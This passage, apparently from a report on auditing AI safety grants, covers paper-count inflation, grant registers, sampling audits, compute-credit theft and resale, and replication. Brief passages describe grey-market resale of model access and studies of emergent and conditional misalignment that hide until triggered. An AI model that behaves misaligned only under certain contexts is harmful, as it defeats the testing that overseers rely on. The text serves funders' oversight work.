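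As of mid-2024, this is a case of missing public output. A web search can't distinguish a game that nobody started from one that a developer worked on for months and abandoned, and nothing in the exchange shows that anyone misused the money. The fund could have checked whether work was done by asking for an unfinished version of the game, the design notes or the code history, and then told donors that it had seen them. An hour of checking would have answered Nicolae's first complaint, that nothing came of the grant, but not whether the game was worth funding.

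One commenter accepted that research and career changes often come to nothing, but argued that a grantee paid to make digital content should nearly always make some. The evaluator's comparison with start-ups is a fair explanation of why the game might not be finished or popular. It is a less persuasive explanation for having no output at all, because a failed software project usually leaves a half-working prototype.

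Nicolae also wrote of numerous other cases, many of them worse, among digital creators, career changers and independent researchers without published papers, but the post does not list them. The colleague at the fund asked for the list to compare it with internal progress reports. This was the right response, since each side had records that the other lacked. Without the list and the number of grants Nicolae looked at, nobody can calculate a failure rate from the post.

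### Why counting papers now says little

Counting papers has always been a crude way to check a grant's output, and AI writing tools have made it much worse. A funder with 60 grants to check may still be tempted to count papers instead of opening them.

The best evidence comes from arXiv, a public archive where researchers post papers before journal review. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that monthly submissions roughly doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then roughly doubled again to 40,363 by September 2026. The archive's artificial intelligence section grew more than sixfold in those last two years, according to The Insider (2026). arXiv's volunteer moderators increasingly see thin papers on narrow topics and single studies that authors have split into several parts.

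On 1 October 2026, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two papers per calendar month, as a stopgap while it improves its moderation. Rejected papers count towards the limit, but a joint paper counts only against the person who uploads it. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the rule by taking turns uploading. A five-person team could still submit ten papers a month, so the limit does little to make paper counts meaningful again.

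Some of the new papers cite work that does not exist. Language models can invent references with plausible authors and titles, and an author who doesn't check them may publish them. In May 2026, arXiv announced one-year bans for authors whose papers contain clear evidence of unchecked AI text. Examples include invented references and leftover chatbot instructions, according to ETV Bharat (2026). Before a ban, a moderator has to flag the problem and a section chair has to confirm it, and authors can appeal. After the ban, authors must get each new paper through peer review before posting it on arXiv.

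The existence check can also include looking up ten references at random, which takes little time. An invented reference shows that nobody read the final text carefully, which is a good reason to check the rest more closely. It doesn't show that the experiments are fake, since a real team may have spent months on careful measurements and then let a chatbot write the literature review just before the deadline.

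Grantees also have less excuse now for producing no account of their work. Turning a folder of notes into a readable three-page report used to take a day or two, and now it might take an hour.

### Public registers of grants

Registers make the first step, finding out who paid whom, easier for outsiders. The largest for this field is Manifund's *Trace*, a free database that combines public records from funders, tax filings and recipients. *Announcing Trace* counts $2.8 billion of AI safety funding since 2003, in more than 4,500 grants from over 700 funders to over 1,800 recipients. Users can look up an organisation's grants, which helps a funder spot other sources of money for the same project. According to Manifund, AI assigned most of the labels for cause areas, and some totals for funders that don't publish their donations are guesses. Trace has pages for grants, funders, recipients and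 charts, but none for the results of the grants.

Manifund also publishes data on its regranting programme, in which it gives budgets to individual experts and lets them choose the recipients. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* covers 331 grants to 201 projects, worth $5.1 million in total. Each entry lists a date, a regrantor, a project and an amount, and the index also includes the regrantor's reasons for funding the larger projects. It doesn't record what happened afterwards. For instance, it lists two payments of $10,000 for three months of contributions to Inspect, an open-source tool for testing models. A reader could find out what the money bought, but would have to look through Inspect's public code history.

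Results appear separately, in fundraising material. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes a few early grants that turned out well, such as a $143,000 grant in 2023 that helped start Timaeus, a research group that later merged with Resolution. The post argues that a few successes can prove the programme's value, because a small number of grants produce most of the benefit. That may be true of the programme's overall return, but a funder could publish the same successes whether 5% or 50% of its other grants had produced nothing.

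A newer site, grantmaking.ai, gives each organisation or researcher a profile that they can update themselves. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes fields for how long their money will last, how much they want to raise and where else they have applied, along with endorsements and comments from reviewers. The founders hope that AI assistants will eventually keep progress and milestones up to date. The site comes closest to recording results, because recipients in its first $1 million round had to promise brief public updates every quarter. Grantees write those updates themselves, so someone would still have to open the links to confirm that the outputs exist.

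Registers also have gaps. Manifund found that Coefficient Giving's public database omits its largest AI safety grant, the $160 million for Resolution. A database that copies from funders will have the same kind of omissions unless it also collects announcements from recipients, as Trace does.

The most useful addition would be one column with a link to the output, the date someone last opened it, and that person's name. "Private, seen by a named reviewer" and "project stopped, write-up available" would be acceptable entries. The column wouldn't require ratings of how much good the whole portfolio of grants did, which are much harder to produce.

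### Checking a random sample

A funder that can't check every grant can check a few at random. Suppose that 6 out of 60 grants produced nothing and the funder picks 10 to examine. The first pick has a 54 in 60 chance of being a grant that delivered. If it did, 53 of the remaining 59 delivered, and so on. The chance that all ten picks delivered is

(54/60) × (53/59) × (52/58) × … × (45/51) ≈ 0.317

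so the chance of finding at least one empty grant is 1 − 0.317, or about 68%. The table shows how this changes with the size of the sample, and what happens if only two grants were empty.

| Grants checked, out of 60 | Chance of finding one if 6 are empty | Chance of finding one if 2 are empty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42% | 16% |
| 10 | 68% | 31% |
| 15 | 84% | 44% |
| 20 | 92% | 56% |
| 30 | 99% | 75% |

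Ten checks will therefore probably reveal a common problem but can easily miss a rare one, so a clean sample is only modest reassurance. If six of the 60 grants were empty, a sample of ten would still come back clean about a third of the time. The chance of a clean sample falls below 5% only if 15 or more were empty.

Larger funders don't need proportionally larger samples. Manifund's regranting index for 2025 lists 146 grants. If 15 grants in a portfolio that size were empty, checking 20 would find at least one about 90% of the time, almost as often as checking 20 from a portfolio of 60. At two hours each, 20 checks would take one person a week, and checking all 146 would take just over seven weeks.

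These figures assume that the checker recognises every empty grant they check. If they accept reassuring emails as evidence and so miss half of the empty grants they check, the 68% falls to about 41%. At that miss rate, 10 careful checks are better than 15 careless ones.

The sample also has to be random. A programme officer who chooses the grants may avoid embarrassing ones without meaning to, and an outside critic is likely to choose the strangest. Someone else should draw the sample after the reports are in, and a grant should stay in it even if the grantee is slow to reply. It makes sense to check every very large grant and sample the rest, since one missing output from a $5 million award matters more than several from travel grants.

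Two commenters on Nicolae's post suggested low-effort ways to do this. One proposed automatically sending every grantee a form that shows their original application and asks what they achieved, with a person auditing some answers at random to encourage honesty. The other preferred outside reviewers, even if they only flagged which projects showed any sign of having happened. The two ideas work well together because the form collects the links, and grantees who know that someone may open them have a reason to make sure they work.

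## Tracing where compute credits went

A dataset can exist and list the right authors even if the award didn't pay for it. With cash, the grantee's own accounts are often the only record of where the money went. Compute credits have a second record because the provider meters every use. A funder with access to that record can see when someone used the credits, how many they used, and on which model or machine, but not why they used them.

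### How a credit award works

The provider adds the awarded credits to an account as a balance. Researchers then create API keys, which are strings of characters that their software sends with each request to the model. The provider charges each request to the key's account, so anyone who has the key can spend the balance.

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word, and they count both the model's input and its output. At $10 per million tokens, a $1,000 award pays for 100 million. Supercomputer centres usually charge for processor time. An experiment that runs on eight processors for three hours uses 24 processor-hours.

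Anthropic recommends that research programmes with several members share one account. The programme's leader can then divide the credits among the researchers, remove people who leave and monitor usage, which makes it easier to notice problems early.

Under Anthropic's *Supplemental Credit Terms* (2024), free credits expire after one year unless the company sets another date, and the holder loses them on closing the account. Holders may not sell or transfer them. OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026) forbid even giving credits away, and the company can cancel the credits or close the account if a holder tries to sell them. OpenAI also makes holders solely responsible for checking that it has deducted the right amount.

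Compute credits are harder to misuse than cash in one way, because they can't be spent directly on personal expenses such as rent. But a holder can sell access to AI models by forwarding a buyer's requests through the account, and the provider's records will show no transfer of credits.

Credits also differ from cash because the provider holds the usage records. The provider is often an AI company, and the researcher may be studying that company's models. A foundation that pays the same researcher's salary can't see the usage figures unless the grantee or the company shares them. The simplest remedy is for the foundation's award to require the grantee to export them.

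### Bitcoin on public supercomputers

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds supercomputers for academic research. One authorised user mined bitcoin on them, earning the digital currency by performing huge numbers of calculations. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Closeout Memorandum* describes how the supercomputing centres caught him.

One weekend, staff at an NSF supercomputing centre noticed odd behaviour in a researcher's account, including an open connection to a site outside the United States. They cut the connection and considered whether someone had broken into the account, but the researcher told them he had started the processes as part of his research. The centre established that the processes were mining bitcoin and alerted the other NSF supercomputing centres, which searched their records of his recent activity. A second centre also found mining and traced it to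 his home and office computers in another state. His home institution then checked its machines and found that he was using them to mine another currency, Litecoin.

He had generated about 78 bitcoins at an estimated cost of more than $152,000. The NSF Office of Inspector General told Congress in March 2014 that the coins were worth between $8,000 and $10,000, so he used at least $15 of public computing for every dollar he gained. By then he was describing the work as tests, but neither university had authorised any such tests. Investigators did not find enough evidence of unauthorised access to prosecute him. Under the agreement that ended the case, he accepted a voluntary exclusion and did community service.

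The useful signals were simple. The first centre reacted to the timing and to where the connection led, before anybody knew what the software did. The second had apparently noticed nothing until a colleague elsewhere gave it a name to search for. Asking the user was fair, but his answer was of little use until someone compared it with the running processes. Both centres froze the accounts of his whole research group, so the response also affected other people.

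CoinDesk's *US Government Bans Researcher for Supercomputer Bitcoin Mining* mentions a Harvard researcher who lost access to the university's research computers after mining dogecoin. Cases like this are known only because someone caught them, so they don't show how many miners went unnoticed.

Diverted AI credits would be harder to recognise from the work itself than mining software in a climate simulation, because a stranger's request to a language model can look much like a researcher's. Timing and location should still help, as should a message to other providers. Sending one would take a funder almost no effort, but the funder ought to wait until it has more than a suspicion, since the message could damage an innocent person's reputation.

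### The market for resold access

Two investigations in 2026 described a busy market in cut-price access to AI models. Okta, a company that sells login security, found more than half a dozen services advertised on underground forums and messaging platforms. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* reports discounts of 70–90% on subscription prices. One service openly said that it pooled many cloud accounts, each with a $100 sign-up bonus, and routed customers' requests through them. It charged 5–15% of the official price per token. Its operators had left a status page exposed, which showed 881 users, 872 of them active.

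Another service claimed to run on credits meant for start-ups. These credits are worth much more, with Google offering AI start-ups up to $350,000 and Anthropic up to $100,000. The evidence is weaker in this case. A sample response in the service's documentation carried a label typical of Google's platform, but Okta found no such label in the responses it tested.

The other investigation concerns China, where the main American models are not officially available. Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, describes "transfer stations", overseas servers that pass Chinese developers' requests to a model and make them appear to come from elsewhere. Some charge as little as 10% of the official price. Their suppliers register accounts in bulk to collect $5 free credits, resell other people's unused quotas, exploit corporate and educational discounts, or split one subscription among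 several users. Some accounts come from stolen credit cards, but Qian could not establish how many. Operators may also sell records of their customers' conversations for profit, but this is unverified. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* notes that her report relies largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence.

None of these sources links research credits to resale. The closest they come is the educational discounts and the unused quotas, and neither Okta nor Qian identifies a research programme as the origin of either. This is only weak evidence that research credits aren't resold, because nobody appears to have traced resold accounts back to such programmes.

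Sold at 5–15% of the official rate, a $1,000 research credit would bring in $50 to $150, which is poor pay for writing a convincing proposal and risking one's reputation. A $50,000 award would bring in $2,500 to $7,500 if it bought access to equally popular models. For small awards, the more likely threat is probably a fake applicant who can submit hundreds of forms. Okta recorded more than 105,000 automated attempts to sign up for one AI video company's free trial, from 251 internet addresses. Its technical post gives a three-year period for these attempts, but Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, gives a single month, so the rate is uncertain.

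Resale can also undermine research when grantees buy model access from resellers. Qian cites German researchers who audited 17 resale services and found that many substituted other models for the ones they advertised. A model that one service sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, while the real model scored almost 84%. A safety team that bought its tokens there would have published results about the wrong system, and the reseller could have read all of the team's unpublished prompts. A funder that gives grantees cash for model access should therefore ask for an invoice from the model's developer or an established cloud company.

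### Stolen keys

The largest known loss of credits in AI safety was a theft from METR, a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI models can do. An AI developer had given METR free credits. In March 2026, an attacker stole one of METR's API keys and, over three weeks, used credits that would have cost about $600,000, according to METR (2026).

A METR researcher had been running AI agents on a personal cloud server, through an app that AI had largely written. The app was supposed to require a login, but a flaw silently disabled that requirement, and the server stayed open to the internet for several days. The server contained a key to METR's general account for public models. METR found no sign that the attacker reached sensitive data, but it has not reported what the attacker did with the access, so this case isn't evidence of resale either.

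METR says nobody noticed sooner partly because its staff often run very large tests that produce strange error messages, so heavy use and errors looked normal. Its internal dashboard did not show everyone the requests that the provider rejected for exceeding rate limits. Because METR wasn't paying, no bill arrived and no budget ran out. At the time, it had no way to set a spending limit on this kind of key.

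Without a spending limit, the loss averaged about $28,600 a day. A cap of $5,000 a day would have limited the loss over three weeks to $105,000, or to at most $10,000 if an alert had also led someone to cancel the key within two days. METR would have to raise the cap during its own large tests, when theft would also be harder to spot.

METR has since added spending alerts where it can, tightened its rules on keeping its keys on personal machines, and begun reviewing apps before researchers put them online. It also told the AI company what had happened. Funders should want this kind of response, and they will hear about fewer leaks if they treat every reported one as misconduct.

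Small teams face the same danger. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes three developers in Mexico whose bill reached about 455 times their usual monthly spending in two days. In Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in*, researchers found 24 AI keys that still worked in a batch of data that malware had copied from 5,871 infected computers. Criminals had released the batch for free as an advertisement.

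### Unrelated work and unspent credits

Some misuse is harder to detect. A student might run a friend's customer-service chatbot on safety credits, as in the earlier example, or a small company might use them to build its product. Usage patterns can help distinguish this from research. A chatbot with real customers tends to produce steady traffic in waking hours, while an experiment often sends thousands of similar prompts in one night and then nothing for a week. But plenty of honest work falls between these patterns. Researchers use models to debug code and edit drafts, and funders should decide in advance whether the credits cover that.

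People also share keys for convenience. If five members of a group use the same key, nobody can tell which of them spent $4,000 last Tuesday, and a student who leaves may keep access for months. This sharing is usually careless rather than dishonest, but if one member misuses credits, there is no record to clear the other four.

Unused credits are a different kind of waste. The best figures come from NERSC, a supercomputer centre that serves the US Department of Energy. Near the end of the first quarter of 2024, NERSC (2024) told its users that more than half of all projects had used less than 8% of their yearly allocation, and that more than a fifth had used nothing. NERSC's *Allocation Reductions* reports that by 1 October, only 39.7% of projects were on pace to use at least 90% of their initial award, while 23.9% had already used that much.

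NERSC takes back some unused computing time and makes it available to other projects. In 2024, a project lost half the difference between its planned and actual use. For example, a team with 10,000 hours that planned to use 2,500 in the first quarter but used only 1,000 would have lost 750. Another Energy Department programme uses fixed thresholds, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information*. A project that has used less than 10% of its hours by 1 November 2026 loses a quarter of the remainder, and one that has used less than 25% by 1 March 2027 loses half. Researchers get an email two weeks before a reduction and can ask for an exemption.

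Slow use of credits is not misconduct, since a team may be waiting for a new employee or an ethics approval, or may have found a cheaper method. Company credits expire, and OpenAI does not extend or renew its research credits, so holders have a reason to run something, however pointless, in the last few weeks. Reviewers should consider this when they see a burst of spending just before expiry. An offer to take back unused credits, without penalizing the holder's next application, would remove most of the temptation.

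### What the published terms require

Public computing programmes tie their awards to a plan much more firmly than AI companies do. ACCESS, which allocates time on NSF-funded computers, limits users to work that matches their approved request. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) also bans use for financial gain and the sharing of login details, and makes the lead researcher responsible for vetting everyone on the project and removing those who leave. The *General terms of use* of NAISS, Sweden's national computing service, similarly limit use to the purpose given in the research plan or other document behind the award.

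The NAIRR Pilot, a US government programme that gives researchers access to public and private computing, asks for the most detail. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) tells applicants to calculate their needs in processor-hours, tokens or dollars, and to explain where the numbers come from. A reviewer can later compare that calculation with the bill.

| Programme | What the applicant provides | Reports | Publication | Time limit |
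|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic research credits | Details of team and topic | None stated | None stated | One year by default |
| OpenAI research credits | Research question and planned use | None stated | Company policy applies | 12 months |
| ACCESS | Request whose goals bind the user | Not in the use policy | Work intended for publication | Not in the use policy |
| NAIRR Pilot | Plan with a detailed compute estimate | Progress reports | Results must be open | 12 months |

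The companies' terms cover the sale of credits clearly but include much less about showing what the credits produced. This is understandable for a $1,000 award. NAIRR proposals go to at least two reviewers, and applicants may wait up to three months for a decision. That process would be unreasonable for a student who wants to run one experiment.

The NAIRR Pilot's first call, in 2024, had less demanding reporting requirements that could serve as a model. It asked projects for updates of about two paragraphs after one month and three months, then a three-page final report. A company could ask holders of small credits for one such paragraph and a link, which would take each of them perhaps ten minutes. An assistant could read a random sample of the replies.

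### Controls and their costs

Most controls take little effort if the funder sets them up at the start. The costs in this table are rough estimates.

| Control | What it helps with | Cost | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate key for each project | Shows which project spent what; limits a leak | Minutes | A holder can use any key for any work |
| Spending cap and alert | Theft, runaway software | Minutes; may stop a real experiment | Someone has to answer the alert |
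| List of permitted network addresses | Stolen keys | An hour or so; awkward for travellers | No help against the grantee |
| Staged release | Large losses, unused credits | A short review at each stage | Delays, if reviewers are slow |
| Monthly usage summary | Sudden changes | Minutes, if software produces it | Gradual misuse looks normal |
| End-of-award report | Comparing spending with output | One to three hours | Arrives after the credits are gone |

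For a $1,000 credit, the balance already caps spending as long as automatic top-up is off. Anthropic's optional top-up service charges the holder's own payment card when the balance runs low, so someone who stole the key could keep spending after the award runs out. Beyond that, a separate key and a one-paragraph report are probably enough.

Releasing credits in stages starts to make sense at around $10,000, and works like the payment tranches described earlier. NAIRR's start-up awards are a good way to do the first stage. Reviewers decide within two weeks, and a team gets up to three months on one machine or service to test its software and measure what a small experiment costs. If 100 prompts cost $8, the funder can reasonably release $800 for 10,000 prompts, plus a margin for mistakes.

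Caps need more judgement. Stopping an experiment two days before a conference deadline does real harm, and the researcher will ask for a much higher cap next time. It might be sensible to set an alert at twice the usual daily spending and a hard stop at ten times, and to let the lead researcher raise both for a planned test. The funder doesn't need to approve each change if the account keeps a record of it.

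Okta also recommends replacing permanent keys with access tokens that expire quickly. This would have done little to stop the bitcoin miner, who had a valid account, but it limits what a thief can do with credentials found in an old file.

### Reconciling a paper with its bill

Suppose a team draws $30,000 in credits and publishes a paper that reports 12 experiments. Each used 1,000 prompts and took 5 samples per prompt, and each sample was 2,000 tokens long. The reported work comes to

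12 × 1,000 × 5 × 2,000 = 120,000,000 tokens

At an assumed price of $10 per million, that costs $1,200. The paper accounts for 4% of the spending, and $28,800 remains.

This looks very bad but may be innocent, because papers report the experiments that worked, and much of the computing goes to work they leave out. The team will have run pilots to find good prompts, and may have restarted a complete run after finding a bug. Often a second model grades the answers, which takes more computing because it has to read each one. The figure of 2,000 tokens may also leave out long instructions or hidden reasoning that the provider charges for.

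AI agents can use far more than anyone would guess from a paper. An agent works in steps, and at each step the model usually re-reads everything that came before. If each of 20 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the finished transcript is 20,000 tokens long, but the model has processed

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 210,000 tokens

or more than ten times as many. An abandoned agent experiment with 1,000 tasks and five attempts at each would then use 1.05 billion tokens, all for a result that might get one sentence in an appendix.

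Here is what the team's explanation might look like at the same price.

| Work | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The 12 reported experiments | 120 million | $1,200 |
| Grading 60,000 answers, at 3,000 tokens each | 180 million | $1,800 |
| Three full runs, with grading, discarded because of bugs | 900 million | $9,000 |
| Abandoned agent experiment | 1,050 million | $10,500 |
| Not yet explained | 750 million | $7,500 |

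The explanation is plausible, but a grantee could have invented every line after the first. Checking it requires four records: the provider's usage export by day, key and model; the team's run logs; the settings files showing which model and how many samples each run used; and a list of who held each key. The checker should first replace the $10 with the real prices, which differ between models and are often lower for text a model re-reads.

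The most expensive days are the easiest place to start. If the export shows $3,000 of spending on the night when the logs record a failed full run on the same model, that $3,000 is accounted for. Three such matches would cover the $9,000. Someone who knows the field could probably do this check in half a day, and the team would need an hour or two to gather the files, assuming it had kept them.

The next step is to ask the team about the remaining $7,500. If the spending is spread thinly over the whole project, it probably went to debugging and small tests that nobody logged. If it all went through one key in a single week, to a model the team never studied, the first thing to rule out is theft. Diversion becomes more likely if the key's holder can't produce any output from that week, or gives an explanation the records contradict, as the bitcoin miner did.

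Spending that is too low for the reported experiments can be more revealing than extra spending, because it has far fewer ordinary causes. If the provider's records show only $300 of spending, the award can't have paid for $1,200 worth of experiments at the assumed price. The team may have had a discount or used another funder's credits. If it had neither, the funder has to ask whether the team ran all the experiments it reported.

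A dishonest grantee can still pass this check by giving the diverted work a plausible name in the logs. Saved outputs make that harder, because the checker can open a few at random and see whether they relate to the funded research.

### When safety testing looks like abuse

Automated filters screen for people who try to get harmful answers out of a model, which safety researchers also do to test whether the safeguards work. Anthropic does not exempt holders of its research credits from its usage policy, and its enforcement team acts when the share of an organisation's prompts that violate the policy passes a threshold. OpenAI also applies its usual policies to safety researchers, and invites them to appeal if they think a warning or suspension was a mistake.

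A suspension is poor evidence of misuse. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people hold research credits, of whom 200 test safeguards and 5 resell access. A filter flags 4 of the 5 resellers and 60 of the 200 testers. Only 4 of the 64 flagged accounts, or about 6%, belong to resellers. A funder who learns of a suspension should ask what the research plan was before drawing any conclusion.

Anthropic can exempt an account if the researcher already works closely with one of its employees, who has to start the approval process. This lets some risky work go ahead with a responsible person nearby, but it also favours people with contacts at the company, which outside critics may lack. The bug bounty is open to more people, but it is better suited to finding jailbreaks than to measuring how often a safeguard fails.

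A fairer procedure would let any approved researcher register a test plan, with dates, API keys and expected types of prompt. The company could then have a person review unusual traffic on those keys before suspending anything. The main drawback is the staff time this would take. Registration would also need limits, since someone could use a false research plan to hide real abuse.

### What usage logs reveal

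Full logs would make every check in this section easier, but they contain the research itself. A team testing a company's model for deception has to send its prompts to that company. If the company keeps and reads them, it can learn the team's findings months before publication. It could prepare a rebuttal, or fix the model's responses to the particular prompts in the paper without fixing the underlying problem. It might also treat the team's next request for access differently, which would be another way for a funder to influence research.

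The terms of public programmes offer some protection. ACCESS uses logged information for administration, accounting, monitoring and security, and shares it with cooperating organisations only for those purposes. NAIRR's private partners include Anthropic and OpenAI, and representatives of every provider sit on the committee that matches projects with computers. But applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask to stay hidden from the non-government partners, an unusual safeguard that Dahan and colleagues describe.

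For most checks, a funder needs only usage totals by day, key and model. These would have been enough to reveal the METR theft and to match most of the $30,000 in the worked example. The funder should limit who sees the totals, because even they can reveal things like a grantee's sudden interest in one company's newest model. If a dispute depends on the content of the prompts, an outside reader can inspect a random selection and report only whether they fit the research plan.

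A company that bills for tokens necessarily knows the totals, and it still processes the prompts if a foundation pays for the tokens in cash. Some providers offer zero data retention, meaning they don't store prompts and answers, and METR has used public models this way. The researcher's own files are then the only copy, so the award has to require the team to keep them. For work on open-weight models, a team can rent processors from a cloud company that has no stake in the findings, and the bill will list hours of use but not the prompts.

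## Testing results by re-running and replicating them

A team can deliver every file it promised and account for every token it used, and its main finding may still be wrong. For example, a bug may have leaked the answers to the lie detector being tested, or the effect may appear only with one wording of the prompt. To find such errors, someone has to reproduce or replicate the result. Reproduction means running the original code on the original data to check whether it produces the reported numbers. Replication means testing the same claim with new data, new code or a new team.

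A funder can choose among four tests, each more thorough than the last. The costs are rough estimates for a single machine-learning paper.

| Test | What it can catch | What it misses | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the code and data | Missing files; code that differs from the paper's description | Invented data; results that came from other code | $10–$100 with an AI agent, a day or more by hand |
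| Reproduce the numbers | Misreported or untraceable figures | Bugs that repeat on every run | Tens of dollars to $10,000, sometimes far more |
| Vary the settings | Findings that depend on one prompt, model or random seed | Flaws common to every version | Several times the cost of one run |
| Replicate with a new team | Lucky samples, hidden bugs, bad data | Assumptions that both teams share | Weeks of skilled work, perhaps $10,000–$100,000 |

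### Inspecting the code and data

Few reviewers have time to read an unfamiliar codebase, but AI agents can now do much of that reading. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an agent compare 100 randomly chosen papers from a leading machine-learning conference with their code. Only 87 of the papers had public code. The agent flagged 609 discrepancies in those 87, and for only 8% of the sample did it find the code behind every result it traced. Eleven researchers examined 120 of the flagged findings and judged two incorrect and another ten trivial.

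The agent's flags were therefore nearly always accurate, though the study doesn't show how many errors the agent missed. Most of the discrepancies were incomplete code or differences between the code and the paper's description, and many of these may not affect the paper's conclusion.

Some papers' claims don't match their released models or code. SAI, a group co-founded by a University of Chicago computer scientist, reviewed the 168 papers that ICML, a leading conference, had chosen for talks in 2026. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), one paper's main selling point was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released model had 6.31% trained, about eight times as many. Another paper included a table of scores from a judge model, but its code contained neither the judge nor any script that could calculate the table.

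Agents report more false errors when they check mathematics and reasoning. *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* reports that human experts confirmed 263 of 316 sampled findings, or 83%, so somebody should check an agent's findings before sending them to a grantee.

### Reproducing the numbers

The best evidence on re-running results comes from outside AI. SCORE, a DARPA-funded programme, brought together 865 researchers to test social and behavioural science papers published from 2009 to 2018. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that data were available for only 24% of a sample of 600 papers. Analysts tried to reproduce 143 papers and matched the published result exactly for 54% and at least closely for 74%. These figures were 77% and 91% when the authors had shared both data and code, but 11% and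 38% when the analysts had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

This is a strong reason to require award recipients to deposit their code and data. The requirement may help less than the gap suggests, because authors who share their files may also be more careful.

A much smaller study of AI research, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, supports the same conclusion. It began with 30 highly cited papers and dropped eight because the team couldn't get the data or hardware. It reproduced six of the other 22 fully and five partly. Among papers that shared code and data, 86% reproduced at least partly. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examined 56,800 papers from five conferences and found that the proportion sharing both code and data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. It estimates that reproducibility rose from 28% to 64% over the same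 period, but it based this on how well the papers were documented and did not re-run them.

SAI did try to run the experiments. It completed the process for 105 papers and reproduced more than 80% of the claims in only eight of them. The median score was below 30%, but it rises to between 42% and 50% if we exclude experiments that never started, stopped early or needed more hardware than SAI had. Much of the shortfall therefore reflects missing files and the price of computing, and the rest doesn't prove that the findings are false. Western University's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* explains that a reproduction can also fail because of poor documentation, a different computer setup or the checker's own mistake.

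SAI estimated the median cost of a full re-run to be about $8,900 at ordinary cloud prices. Seventeen papers would each have cost more than $100,000 to re-run, and one nearly $2.2 million. A funder can save most of this by choosing one central claim and re-running only the smallest experiment that supports it.

Four of the papers relied on AI models that are no longer available, so nobody can repeat those experiments. Safety research is especially prone to this problem because much of it studies commercial models, which companies retire. If the team saved every prompt and response, someone checking the work later can at least recalculate the scores.

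### Varying the settings

A faithful re-run repeats the original team's choices as well as its experiment. SCORE tested how much choices of analysis matter by giving the data from each of 100 papers to at least five independent analysts, who each chose their own method. Only 34% of the new analyses found almost exactly the same effect size as the original paper, but 74% reached the same conclusion. 24% found no effect or an unclear one, and 2% found the opposite effect.

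A small change in setup can make most of an AI safety result disappear. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model learns from harmful examples in one narrow area and then behaves badly in others. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) gave a model eight harmful examples about finance and then asked it other questions. About 32% of its answers were misaligned when the examples appeared as demonstrations, but fewer than 1% were when the same text appeared as documents.

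The first experiments used a single set of eight examples, so the gap could have been specific to that set. The team then drew ten new sets and asked 64 questions with each. The gap was 30 percentage points (95% confidence interval 20 to 41), and examples about sports gave almost the same result. The finding holds when the examples change but depends heavily on how they are presented, which an exact re-run of either version alone would not have shown.

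The same problem affects safety fixes. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment until something in the context triggers it. A checker who reuses the original test questions could confirm a fix that doesn't work. Results from automated audits, in which one model questions another to draw out bad behaviour, also depend on the setup. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), the auditing model sometimes found less bad behaviour when it was given a codebase.

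Testing every combination of settings gets expensive. Three prompts, three models and three random seeds make 27 combinations, which cost $2,700 to test at $100 per run. Changing one setting at a time takes seven runs and costs $700, but it can miss problems that appear only when two settings change together. The checker should choose the variations, since the original team knows which ones work.

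### Replicating with a new team

In SCORE's final and most demanding test, Tyner and colleagues tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers with data that the original authors had not used (*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, 2026). Other researchers reviewed the plans in advance, and the typical replication was large enough that it would almost certainly detect an effect of the original size.

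The replications met the usual standard, a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original, for 49% of the papers. The median effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 to 0.10. Some shrinkage was inevitable because the project chose only positive results, which are more likely to be overestimates. The team also applied twelve other definitions of success, and the rates ranged from 29% to 75%. A funder who pays for a replication should therefore define success before anyone sees the data.

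In biomedicine, starting a replication was often the hardest part. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, planned to repeat 193 experiments but managed only 50. The data they needed to plan the experiments properly were public for only four of the 193. According to the Center for Open Science, about half of the replication attempts in earlier cancer biology and psychology projects succeeded, a rate similar to SCORE's.

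The type of test can make a large difference to the success rate. *Epidemiological characteristics and prevalence rates of research reproducibility across disciplines*, a review of many fields, found a success rate of 54% across 177 re-tested studies, but 89% among the 35 in which researchers had only re-analysed data.

AI safety has no comparable project, so nobody knows what proportion of its findings would replicate. The 49% from psychology and economics is a poor estimate for AI safety, because researchers in those fields often can't collect thousands of new observations in an afternoon, as AI safety researchers can. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that AI researchers have little incentive to refute published results, and that safety findings should stay provisional until other teams have tried. Replicating everything would use up much of the field's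 money and staff, so it makes more sense to start with the results that other people are about to build on.

### The paper that MIT disowned

In November 2024, a doctoral student in economics at MIT posted a paper about an AI tool at an unnamed American company with more than 1,000 researchers. The student claimed that teams using the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations. The student submitted the paper to the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*, and newspapers covered it widely. AI safety funders also support studies that depend on a company's private data.

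Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists thanked in a footnote to the paper, came to doubt it and took their concerns to the university. MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* describes a confidential review in early February 2025. That May, the university announced that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data. Privacy law prevents MIT from publishing the review's findings, so outsiders still don't know exactly what was wrong.

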